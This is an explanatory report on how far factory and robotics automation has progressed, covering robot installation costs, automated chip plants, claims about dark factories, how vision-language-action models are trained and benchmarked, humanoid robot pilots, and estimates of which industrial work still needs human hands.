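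A lot of the work in these industries involves the same object arriving in the same place many times a day. In car plants, robots spot-weld bodies, spray paint and lay sealant. Elsewhere they stack boxes on pallets, drive screws, remove sharp edges from gears and put parts into CNC machines. The IFR's photographs show small robot arms testing smartphones and fast overhead ones placing egg tarts in their packaging. Egg tarts vary in size, so that line also needs a vision system. Robot purchases can change sharply from year to year in the industries with the least predictable work. Chinese food companies bought 86% more robots in 2024 and 37% fewer in 2025, by Popa's account, and installations in textiles fell by 92%.

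Robots per worker measures equipment and is a poor guide to how much of the work machines do. If a plant replaces ten old robots with one faster one, its ratio falls even if it hires nobody.

### Why the arm is the cheap part

A small six-axis arm that lifts less than 8 kg costs about $20,000 to $25,000, according to a director of the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman quoted in *Time and Money*, an article on Engineering.com. Putting it to work costs another four to six times as much. Yaskawa Motoman's ready-made welding station, including tooling, power supplies and safety equipment, cost about $150,000.

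Much of the cost of installing a robot arm is for stationary equipment. According to *The Real Cost of Robotics*, the arm needs a heavy pedestal, which costs several thousand dollars, and a fast arm also needs a cage with sensors and an emergency stop, which costs several thousand more. Collaborative robots can do without the cage because they move slowly enough to be safe near people. The arm comes without a hand, so the buyer has to choose or design a gripper for each product.

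*Industrial Robot Integration*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, breaks down the cost of a typical installation:

| Item | Share of the total | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and its controller | 30–40% | $40,000–90,000 |
| Gripper and tooling | 10–20% | $12,000–40,000 |
| Fixtures that hold and present the parts | 10–15% | $10,000–30,000 |
| Guards and safety scanners | 8–12% | $8,000–25,000 |
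| Controls, integration and programming | 25–35% | $35,000–80,000 |
| Commissioning and training | 5–8% | $6,000–15,000 |

On these figures, the whole installation costs about three times as much as the arm. The Boston Consulting Group, cited by The Robot Report, similarly advises budgeting at least three times the robot's price, or four to five times if the job needs conveyors or other extra machinery. The Yaskawa Motoman multiple is higher, probably because it refers to a small, cheap arm, and a cage or a week of programming costs nearly as much for a cheap arm as for an expensive one. The industry's totals give a similar ratio. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's robot installations at $16.7 billion, and the IFR presentation puts annual turnover for complete systems, including software and accessories, at $50 billion, although the two figures may not cover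 exactly the same sales.

The table also gives a rough idea of what an AI without a body could save. If it did all the controls and programming for free, the installation would be at most 25–35% cheaper, and in practice less, since that row includes wiring and control cabinets. The steel, the gripper and the arm would cost the same. But money may not be the main constraint. Müller reports that few companies use robots, and that the specialist firms that design and install robot systems are quite often the bottleneck. If a shortage of engineers is holding back orders, AI that did much of their desk work could matter more than the savings suggest.

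### A chip plant where nobody carries the wafers

Chip plants have gone further than almost any other kind of factory in removing people from the handling of materials. A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a plant builds hundreds of chips, goes through hundreds of operations. Even a person standing still in a cleanroom can give off hundreds of thousands of particles a minute, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Automation Reduces Contamination and Costs within Semiconductor Fab Cleanrooms*, and a single particle can ruin a chip.

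In 1970, IBM engineer Bill Harding proposed automating the whole process with a line that would turn out finished circuits in less than a day. At the time, they spent about a month passing through dozens of manual workstations. *The first automated semiconductor manufacturing system in the industry* (Wu, 1988) summarizes IBM's experience of running a system designed in the early 1970s. Ordinary production took much longer to automate. Even in the generation of IBM plants before its East Fishkill factory in New York, staff identified boxes of wafers by bar code and carried them between machines, occasionally taking one to the wrong machine (Automation World, *Making Every Chip Count*). At East Fishkill, which opened in 2002 and used larger wafers, one box could hold up to $2 million worth of finished product, and a single wrong step could ruin all of it.

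So the plant moved the boxes automatically. In a typical system, a small vehicle runs along a rail under the ceiling and lowers a sealed box onto the front of a processing machine. A robot inside the machine takes out the wafers one at a time and puts them back afterwards. Another vehicle then takes the box to its next machine, or to a storage rack if that machine is busy. At IBM's plant, unless a machine failed, a person could touch a wafer only when it went into its box at the beginning and came out at the end, about a month later. eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation* gives this account and reports an estimate that fully automating a chip plant cost $100 million or more.

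Several layers of software direct this traffic. The equipment maker Applied Materials says a new plant's needs include an execution system to track the wafers, a control system for the vehicles, planning software, statistical checks on the measurements and a separate system to manage maintenance. Plants later add run-to-run control. If the last batch's coating was 2% too thick, for instance, this software shortens the next coating step. Applied Materials' *Nanochip Fab Solutions* compares the stages of automation to the five levels of self-driving cars. Automatic transport is level 1, real-time dispatching and run-to-run control are level 2, and many manufacturers were moving to level 3.

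Automation in chip plants has replaced the people who carried wafers and most of the machine operators, but not the people who maintain the machines. Although nobody touches a wafer during its month-long journey through the plant, technicians may open many of the machines along the way to inspect parts, replace worn ones and recalibrate. They do this because a machine that has drifted slightly will spoil wafers without stopping. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, said in April 2026 that preventive maintenance still relied heavily on manual work and was a key constraint on fully autonomous plants. Part of the difficulty is a lack of common standards. According to SEMI's white paper, companies agree on standards in principle more than they have acted on them.

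### Robots that build robots

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and CNC controllers, is the usual example of machines reproducing themselves. In 2003 the magazine *Business 2.0* reported that Fanuc's robots had been building other robots since 2001, at about 50 a day, and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. A Fanuc vice-president told the magazine that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. People still repeat these figures, often in the present tense.

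There is no particular reason to doubt that the assembly robots could do this, because their products are nearly identical and Fanuc could design each part so that a robot can pick it up and fasten it. But at 50 robots a day, a 30-day run would use the parts for 1,500 robots, each with several motors, gearboxes and lengths of cable. Somebody has to make those parts and bring them to the line. Fanuc makes its own motors and controllers, but like most of its competitors it has bought precision gearboxes from specialist suppliers. The phrase "can run for as long as 30 days" also describes the longest run, and the usual one may be much shorter.

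Fanuc's rival Yaskawa also uses its robots to assemble robots, according to the caption of a Yaskawa picture in the IFR's collection. The caption is good evidence that robots do some of the assembly, but it doesn't specify how much. The claim that robots build robots would be true even if they only drove the screws on the base and people did everything else.

Long unattended runs are hard because the more machines a line has, the more often one of them fails. Suppose a line has 20 machines, and each needs a person about once every 1,000 hours, perhaps because a part jams or a sensor gets dirty. Nearly six weeks of continuous work between faults is decent reliability for one machine, but the line as a whole needs somebody every 50 hours. To average one stop in 30 days, each machine would have to run for 14,400 hours, or about 20 months, between faults. In a factory with 500 such machines,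 each would have to run for 41 years. Spare machines and stocks of half-finished parts help, since the rest of the line can carry on while one machine waits for repair, but for large plants it is nearly always cheaper to keep technicians on site.

### How dark is a dark factory?

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory is one that could in theory run with the lights off because nobody works there. A well-known example is the smartphone plant that the Chinese company Xiaomi opened in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. Xiaomi says that the plant can make 10 million phones a year and run around the clock, and that its key processes are 100% automated. Many press and social media accounts add that it makes a phone every second with no workers.

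The stated speed of one phone per second doesn't match the capacity of ten million phones a year. At that speed, a plant running nonstop would make 31.5 million a year. To make ten million, it would need to produce one every 3.2 seconds, or slightly faster if it ever stops. One phone per second might be the peak rate, or someone may have misquoted a number.

"100% of key processes" is also a much narrower claim than "no people". A company could reasonably decide that unpacking components, clearing jams, repairing phones that fail a test and fixing the machines are not key processes. The plant also starts with chips, screens and cameras from other factories. The advertised figures don't include the longest time a line has run without a technician, which would be the best single test of whether it is dark.

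Philips makes electric razors with 128 robot arms at an older plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands. Popular accounts say the only people there are nine quality inspectors, but when John Markoff visited for *The New York Times* in 2012, he found several dozen workers per shift. That was about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China, where people did by hand what the arms did in Drachten. The Drachten plant needed far fewer workers, but it could not have run without them.

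The places that do run unattended tend to be smaller. Once a machine shop's staff have set up a job and made a good first piece, they can load a rack with metal blocks in the evening and let a robot feed the mill until morning. The work stops when the blocks run out, a cutter breaks or metal chips clog the machine. This kind of automation moves the human work to the day shift and gets more hours out of an expensive machine.

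### Machines that make machines

If machines already do most of the work of making machines, an AI that can control them would be close to controlling its own supply of equipment. Following how one product is made, such as the robot arm that loads the mill, helps show how close.

Machinery shapes nearly every part of the arm. The body starts as an aluminium or iron casting, which a foundry makes by pouring molten metal into a mould, often with a good deal of machinery. CNC machines then cut the surfaces where the joints fit, and other computer-driven machines cut and grind the gears. Winding machines make the motor coils. For the controller, a line of placement machines puts hundreds of tiny components on each circuit board faster and more accurately than any person could.

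People work mostly between these steps. They move castings from the foundry to the machine shop, set up the first part of each batch and investigate parts that fail inspection. In final assembly, robots can press in bearings and tighten bolts, but people more often thread the cables through the joints, because a cable changes shape when pulled. After assembly, a specialist firm has to design the arm's gripper and fixtures, and technicians have to install the arm.

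The mill itself has a similar history, since its parts come from other mills. Almost all the machine tools that Japan now makes, by value, are numerically controlled, but that describes how the finished machines work, not how the factory builds them. Building the most precise ones still depends partly on hand scraping, a very old skill. After a machine has ground the long flat surfaces that the table slides on, a worker coats a reference surface with dye, rubs it against each ground surface to mark the high spots, and scrapes them away a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time. The worker repeats this until the dye marks are spread evenly. Cheaper machines often use bought-in rails that need little or no scraping, so the need for hand scraping limits production of the best machines more than production of machine tools in general.

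The robot statistics are only weak evidence of how quickly the remaining steps are disappearing. By Müller's figures, metal and machinery companies installed 88,777 robots in 2024, up from 66,115 in 2022. But that category combines makers of industrial machinery with makers of ordinary metal products such as shelving, and a robot that stacks finished shelves on a pallet counts the same as one that assembles gearboxes.

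## How neural networks control robots, and what those robots do at work

A robot arm that returns to saved positions needs each part to arrive in the same place. A neural network can relax this requirement by computing each movement from current camera images. Most current systems of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The term dates from 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced its RT-2 model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the field from RT-2 to models that let robots clean homes they have never been in before.

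### Learning from demonstrations

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text on the web what a mug looks like and what "the left-hand drawer" means. To teach it how to move things, people control a robot remotely, or teleoperate it, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies. Software records the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the operator's commands. At 50 recordings a second, an hour gives 180,000 examples of what a competent person did next.

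During training, the model receives the images, instruction and joint angles from one of these moments and predicts the operator's next movements. The training software measures the difference between the prediction and what the operator did, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. This method, called imitation learning, scores the model only on how closely its predictions match the operator's movements, not on whether they would have picked up the mug.

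Imitation has a well-known weakness. Suppose the gripper drifts 5 mm from the path an operator would have taken. The cameras then show a scene slightly unlike any in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse and the drift grows. Recordings in which the operator makes a mistake and recovers from it help with this. It also helps to predict a short sequence of movements at once, because the model then makes fewer separate decisions that can go wrong. In symbols, the model looks at the scene at time t and outputs

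```
A(t) = [a(t), a(t+1), ..., a(t+H-1)]
```

where each a is one movement of the whole robot and H is the number of movements in the sequence, or "chunk". With H = 50 and 50 movements a second, a chunk lasts one second. The robot carries out some or all of it, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts the next chunk. If the mug has moved in the meantime, the new chunk should go to the new place.

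A robot that waits for the model after each chunk will keep stopping. Nvidia's GR00T N1 takes about 64 milliseconds to compute 16 movements, which last 133 milliseconds at its rate of 120 a second, so the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. But the next chunk may follow a slightly different plan, making the robot jerk when it switches. Real-time chunking avoids this because it keeps the movements that the robot will make during the calculation unchanged and fits the rest of the new chunk to them.

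### Tokens and noise

A language model outputs tokens, items from a fixed list, such as pieces of words. Joint movements are continuous quantities, so developers have to convert between the two. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 intervals and treated each interval as a token. If the gripper can move up to 50 mm either way in one step, an interval is about 0.4 mm wide. This method needs no change to the language model, but it is slow. If each movement takes seven numbers, a chunk of 50 movements takes 350 tokens, and the model produces them one after another. OpenVLA, an open model that works this way, runs at about 6 steps a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. Newer versions compress the sequence first, using the same mathematics as JPEG images, and train up to five times faster.

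The other main approach starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement gradually. Its most popular form is flow matching. During training, the software takes a movement *a* that an operator made and a random number *e*, and mixes them:

```
x = (1 - s) e + s a
```

Here s runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the operator's movement. The network receives x, s and the camera images, and learns to predict a − e, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, the software draws a new random number and follows the predicted direction in small steps. If the random number is −0.8 and a suitable movement is 0.4, the direction is 1.2, and ten steps of 0.12 reach 0.4. The software does this for every joint and every movement in the chunk at the same time, so a long chunk takes no more steps than a short one. Diffusion, a closely related method, trains the network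 to remove the noise a little at a time.

The random start keeps the robot from averaging different ways of doing a task. Suppose that half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right. A network that only minimizes its average squared error will tend to predict something in between, which sends the gripper into the cup. With flow matching, the robot goes left or right depending on the random number it started from. Tokens also allow the model to choose one side. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used flow matching in its π0 model, which computes a chunk in about 73 milliseconds and can send a robot 50 movements a second. Kadam and Parsa call the method the current default in the most advanced systems.

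### A slow planner and a fast controller

Large models interpret instructions better than small ones but run too slowly for a robot to react when a plate starts slipping from its grip. Many developers therefore use two networks. *Helix*, which describes the first VLA from the Californian humanoid robot company Figure, gives a typical arrangement. A large network interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a summary to a small one, which uses the summary and the latest camera images to update the robot's movements 200 times a second. In other systems, the large network outputs an ordinary sentence, such as "pick up the sponge", for a separately trained controller to follow. The sentence carries less information than an internal summary, but an engineer can read it when something goes wrong.

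Humanoid robots, shaped roughly like people so they can work in places built for people, also have to stay upright. Reaching for a low shelf shifts the robot's weight, so its legs and waist have to move with its arm. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, below the other two, that coordinates these movements and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

### Practice in simulation and on real robots

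Figure trained the balance network in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Balancing suits reinforcement learning, in which the software tries many movements, scores the results and makes the successful movements more likely. A simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. Developers also vary the simulated friction, weights and motor strengths at random, so that the real robot's properties lie within the range the network was trained on.

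Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking, since a simulator has to get the contact between a finger and a plastic bag roughly right. So developers have begun to use reinforcement learning on real robots as well, usually after training by imitation. Physical Intelligence did this for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. It combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts, and trained the model to judge how much better or worse than expected each movement turned out. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of these tasks, the robot did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often.

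Most such training still involves human help. *BEE* (2026) concerns tasks in which an error of a few millimetres undoes all the robot's progress. Letting a real robot explore freely would take too long, so a person steps in when it goes wrong. The method learns which parts of these corrections are consistent. For example, a person may always lower the gripper by the same amount but move it sideways less carefully. Across three real tasks and one simulated one, the method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for the better of two other reinforcement learning methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

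A "world model", which predicts what the cameras will see after a movement, can provide some of the feedback instead. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used one to improve a robot that had learned four tasks by imitation. The real robot's average success rate rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. It rose from 22% to 68% for a task with a laptop, and from 23% to 49% for pushing a T-shaped block into position. The gains in both papers are large, but they are for a few chosen tasks and don't show that the robot would do better at others.

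### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from text people had already written for other reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record robot joint angles. RT-1, an early Google model, was trained on about 130,000 recorded attempts from 13 robots, and its developers found that variety in the data mattered more than quantity. π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of teleoperation, and the Chinese model LingBot-VLA on about 20,000. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to record 10,000 hours. That isn't much labor for a large company, but the company also needs robots for the operators and many different places to use them.

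Video of people doing chores is much cheaper. It shows hands handling real objects but contains no robot commands, so a model has to learn how human movements correspond to a robot's. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to find its way through cluttered rooms from human video alone. Figure has since built Index, a phone app that pays people to upload videos of their everyday tasks. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), more than 44,000 people contributed each week, and by early September they were adding 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Index would receive 10,000 hours of video, as much as π0's teleoperation data, in under five hours. Checks for duplicates and cheating remove some of it.

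爱范儿 also reports that Figure trained models on four amounts of this video, the largest eight times the smallest, and that the error in predicting movements fell smoothly with each doubling. A similar pattern encouraged AI companies to build much larger language models. An eightfold range is narrow, though, and prediction error doesn't measure the share of beds a robot manages to make.

### Benchmarks and real rooms

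Some of the highest published success rates are weak evidence of how well a robot would do in a new room. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, several models score about 98%, including some that had no earlier training on robots. When testers moved the objects slightly from their usual positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to zero. In another test, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose reduced success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the written instruction. The models had apparently memorized much of the benchmark.

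Models score lower on harder tests. The best score on the simulated part of the RoboDojo benchmark in December 2026 was 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). On cheap physical arms, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that every model moved a pen from one place to another in 70–95% of attempts, but none sorted objects by a chosen colour in more than 10%.

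Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 and tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Its success rate was 30–100% higher than an earlier model's in relative terms, depending on the kind of task, and it worked 20–30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the robot closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from 0%, and moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, up from 29%. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from 0%. It succeeded 96% of the time when handling car parts on a Mercedes-Benz production line.

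Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026 is more informative about unfamiliar surroundings. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, collected no data in them, and sent in its humanoid robots to do three chores. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots too. There was no partial credit, and if a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. To find out how much the Index videos helped, Figure also tested a model that had the same design and the same training on the chores, but without the videos. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reproduces the counts:

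| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

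Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, which is the number most reports use, though 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

The homes were unfamiliar to the robots, but 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had trained them on all three chores in other places and used a separate version of the model for each chore. The robots were also slow. The rules allowed a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

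The comparison with 9% probably makes Index look better than it should, because the model without Index started from random numbers. Developers normally start from a vision-language model, as Figure did for Helix 02. The test therefore shows that training on the videos is much better than no earlier training, but not how much better it is than the usual kind. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 provides part of that information. Helix 02 had needed data from the place where it would work, and 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched its success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much task-specific data. Some of Figure's competitors say the model doesn't really generalize at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). A 56% success rate with new objects in 30 new homes is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that claim, though all 30 homes were in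 one region and Figure ran the test itself.

### Why 99% is not enough

The toy-tidying result looks poor partly because the robot had to succeed about 14 times in a row. If each toy had the same independent chance p of reaching the basket, then p^14 = 0.40, and p is about 94%. The same calculation for the towel result gives about 89% per towel. A robot that puts away 94% of toys would be useful in a living room, where somebody can pick up the rest.

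On a production line, the same arithmetic works against the robot. Suppose a product goes through 50 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure spoils it. The share of good products is

```
0.99^50 = 0.605
```

or about 61%. For 90% of the products to be good, each step has to succeed 99.8% of the time. For 99%, it has to succeed 99.98% of the time, which is one failure in 5,000. By this standard, a 96% success rate on a car line is a long way short, even though it is very good for a neural network. If a robot at that level handled one part a minute, it would fail 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

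Few factories would scrap the product after every failure, however, since somebody could fix the problem. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step process averages one failure for every two products, so a line that makes one product a minute would need help 30 times an hour. That would occupy at least one full-time worker, and perhaps several if the line is long.

It would be better for the robot to notice the failure and try again. If a step succeeds 99% of the time, a second attempt is just as likely to work, and the failure does no damage, then the chance of success within two attempts is 99.99%. Over 50 steps, this gives 99.5% good products. So detecting mistakes can help more than a large improvement in the first attempt. These assumptions suit a robot that misses a part and can reach for it again, but not one that cracks a screen or drops a screw into a gearbox. A robot that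 fails because it has misjudged the shape of a part will also probably misjudge it the second time.

The arithmetic also shows why most factories still use conventional arms. An arm that repeats a taught movement in a fixed position may fail less than once in many thousands of cycles. A VLA is most likely to be worth using where parts arrive jumbled or the product changes too often to justify new trays and programs, because the alternative there is usually a person.

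### Language models operating robots

General language models have also begun to control robots, often by writing programs for them. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test of how much the company's Claude model could help people with no robotics background. Eight Anthropic researchers, in two teams, tried to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude finished more of the tasks and took about half as long. Claude could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

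By the following summer, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, could do some of the same tasks without a human team. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports three trials in which a researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed, which included connecting to the robot's camera and laser sensor. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the other team 361. The human teams had spent most of their time finding out how the robot's software worked and trying different approaches, whereas much of Opus 4.7's code ran the first time.

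But Opus 4.7 didn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. The human volunteers had managed to bring the ball back with a handheld controller after some practice, by watching where it went and adjusting the next nudge. Their programs for doing this automatically had also failed, and only a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked. The robot came with software that controlled its legs, so Opus 4.7 didn't have to work out how to walk. Ilie and colleagues note that Anthropic had made no special effort to train the model for robotics.

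Language models have since overtaken dedicated robot models on at least one ranking. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, combines results from many benchmarks into an index that gives the odds of one model outscoring another. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the leader two years earlier, were about 100 to 1.

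Odds like these compare two systems without measuring whether either is good enough to use. On the real robots in RoboDojo, the best language model fully completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for the same half hour, and would rarely need that long. Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026 the best system could do a quarter of their tasks reliably, meaning in at least four out of five attempts, and by November it could do 43%.

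Playground estimates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the top system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, each in about three minutes and for $12. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster estimate depends on three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the rise. The faster pace may still be real. Across 21 language models, skill with robots mostly follows skill at coding, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank well above what their coding scores predict. Playground suggests that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots. If so, the faster pace could continue for a while, because the companies have only just begun.

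A language model can also work with a VLA, planning the job while the VLA moves the arm. Companies no longer need to build the VLA themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload recordings from their own robots, adapt the company's latest model to their task, and run it over the internet. Every step except making the recordings happens through a computer.

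### Humanoid robots at work

News reports can describe a company as "deploying humanoids" whether it has announced a production line, is trying out one robot beside a conveyor, or relies on robots to ship its goods. The number of robots shipped doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, of which Agibot, a company in Shanghai, shipped more than 5,000. Factories installed 603,000 conventional industrial robots that year, or 46 for every humanoid shipped. There is no full count for 2026 yet, but even if humanoid shipments grew tenfold, they would be only about a fifth of the 655,000 industrial robots that the IFR expects for the year. Many of the humanoids went to universities, reception desks, stage shows and centres where people teleoperate them to record training data. Recording data is useful to the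 robots' makers, but it doesn't replace factory workers.

BMW's trial with Figure is among the best documented cases of factory work. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them for welding. BMW says they moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped make over 30,000 cars (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). That is about one part every 50 seconds and three parts per car. The plant needed extra safety barriers and better 5G coverage for the trial.

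BMW says the trial lasted ten months. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, describes daily ten-hour shifts over 11 months. But 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, and ten months contain more than 200 weekdays, so either the robots did not work every day or they were idle for much of many shifts. The work was productive in the sense that the parts went into cars BMW sold. It was still a pilot, because BMW was testing whether the robot could load sheet metal, a job conventional arms have done for decades. Sacra reports that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots have since gone to the plant, which suggests BMW was satisfied enough to continue.

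Xiaomi has given unusually exact figures for a smaller trial at its electric car plant. In March 2026 it said that its humanoid robots had worked for three hours without help at a nut-fitting station, kept up with the line's 76-second cycle, and placed the nuts correctly on both sides at once 90.2% of the time. Roughly one cycle in ten failed, so a person would have had to fix something about every 13 minutes.

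UBTECH, another Chinese maker, had more than 1.3 billion yuan of orders for its Walker humanoids in 2025. Several of the largest came from data-collection centres. Early in 2026 the company said the Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. A robot that works at half a person's speed may still pay for itself by working two or three shifts a day, but only if nobody has to stand next to it.

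Warehouses offer some of the clearest commercial use. In 2024 the logistics company GXO announced a research programme with Apptronik's Apollo robot, starting in the laboratory. The same year, GXO began paying for Digit, a robot from Agility Robotics, to do productive work at a warehouse in Georgia, as it would pay for any other service. Digit lifts plastic boxes from wheeled robots onto a conveyor. The scale is modest. Digit had moved 100,000 boxes by November 2025, fewer than 300 per working day.

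In January 2026 Tesla said that it would stop making two of its car models and use their space in Fremont, California, for a line that could eventually build a million Optimus humanoid robots a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, acknowledged at the time that Optimus was not yet doing any significant work in Tesla's factories. The plan shows that Tesla expects to sell or use the robots, but it isn't evidence that they can do a job.

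Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, far more than all the humanoids ever shipped. Most are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or packages. Amazon's AI model DeepFleet plans their routes so that they don't get in each other's way, and Amazon says it cuts their travel time by 10%. The model doesn't have to control grasping. It improves robots that are already working, so a small percentage gain applies to a million of them.

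Price is no longer the main obstacle to trying a humanoid robot. The American company 1X advertises its NEO home robot for $20,000, or $499 a month. The purchase price is about that of a small industrial arm before installation. The Chinese company Unitree introduced a smaller humanoid in 2025 for about $6,000. A $20,000 robot that lasted three years and worked 2,000 hours a year would cost a little over $3 an hour, before electricity and repairs. But that doesn't include the people who help the robot. Salvador reports that NEO's owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar or complicated chores. If an expert on $20 an hour had to watch one robot the whole time, labour would cost six times as much as the machine. An expert who could supervise 20 robots would add only $1 an hour to the cost of each.

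## Which production work still needs hands

Robots matter only for work that nobody could do from a desk, and much industrial work is desk work. In 2026 Binder estimated how much industrial work could not be done from a desk in a hypothetical economy that uses everything it makes to build more of itself. Binder started from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In the hypothetical economy, construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers make up most of the output. Restaurants, nurseries and law firms nearly disappear because they don't help build robots.

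Binder then looked at the jobs people do in the remaining industries. O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists the activities that make up each job. According to O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities*, these are general types of behaviour that occur in many jobs, such as estimating sizes and quantities. Binder counted each activity in proportion to the number of people who perform it, and sorted the activities into five categories by what it would take to automate them. Here the first row combines two of the categories, and the last three rows divide up the manual one:

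| What the work requires | Share of all the labour |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the activity is unnecessary), or a remote worker | about 53% |
| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or reading instruments | 8% |
| Movement and dexterity in factories | about 17% |
| Movement and dexterity outdoors | about 11% |
| Movement and dexterity in maintenance and repair | about 6% |

Before rounding, the manual rows add up to 33%. Factories account for half of that, field work for 32% and maintenance and repair for 18%.

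The remote work is mostly routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. To do the work in the second row, an AI would need sensors on the truck or crane and a connection to its controls. Driverless haul trucks already work in some mines. Fixed cameras and instruments could do most of the looking and measuring, and a drone or a four-legged robot could take readings in awkward places.

The 33% includes work that machines can do, such as lifting a casting into a mill, which robot arms have done for decades. Binder's economy also has no nurses or cooks, so the figure doesn't measure the share of today's American jobs that need hands.

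### How much rests on the classification

The percentages depend on Binder's own sorting of the activities and on how the method counts them. Suppose the economy needs 100,000 electricians, and 12 of the 20 activities on their list are manual. The method adds 60,000 workers to the manual total, because it weights all activities equally, however long they take. If those 12 activities fill nine-tenths of an electrician's day, it should add 90,000.

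A single activity can also contain several kinds of work. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, used language models to split 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions, or about eight each. When they grouped the actions by meaning and compared how exposed each group was to AI, physical work with tools was at one extreme and planning and design at the other. Repairing a pump involves both, because somebody has to work out why it has stopped and then undo the bolts. Putting the whole repair into one category obscures the diagnosis, which an AI could do remotely.

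Binder's ranking of the manual work, with factories easiest and maintenance hardest, has some independent support. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O*NET tasks on features such as how much they depend on unwritten know-how and how much data exists to learn from. Maintenance, agriculture and construction scored as the least exposed to automation.

Binder is more optimistic about construction than that result might suggest. Excavators, concrete pumps and cranes already supply most of the force on an industrial site. People still lay and join pipes in trenches, tie steel reinforcement, and catch and bolt hanging beams. Binder thinks this work is coarse enough for machines to do. Nobody has had a reason to build those machines, in Binder's view, because no controller could run them. This is an overall impression, and Binder acknowledges not having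 graded the tasks one by one. Binder also assumes an AI as capable as a person and considers only whether a machine could carry out its decisions, whereas Schaal's index counts unwritten know-how against automation.

### Wires and other floppy things

Machines already do the skilled part of many factory jobs that look manual. An automatic screwdriver can detect a crossed thread from the resistance, and an ultrasonic welder can splice two wires. A person often just brings the parts and lines them up. Wires are harder to line up because they don't stay where a person or robot puts them.

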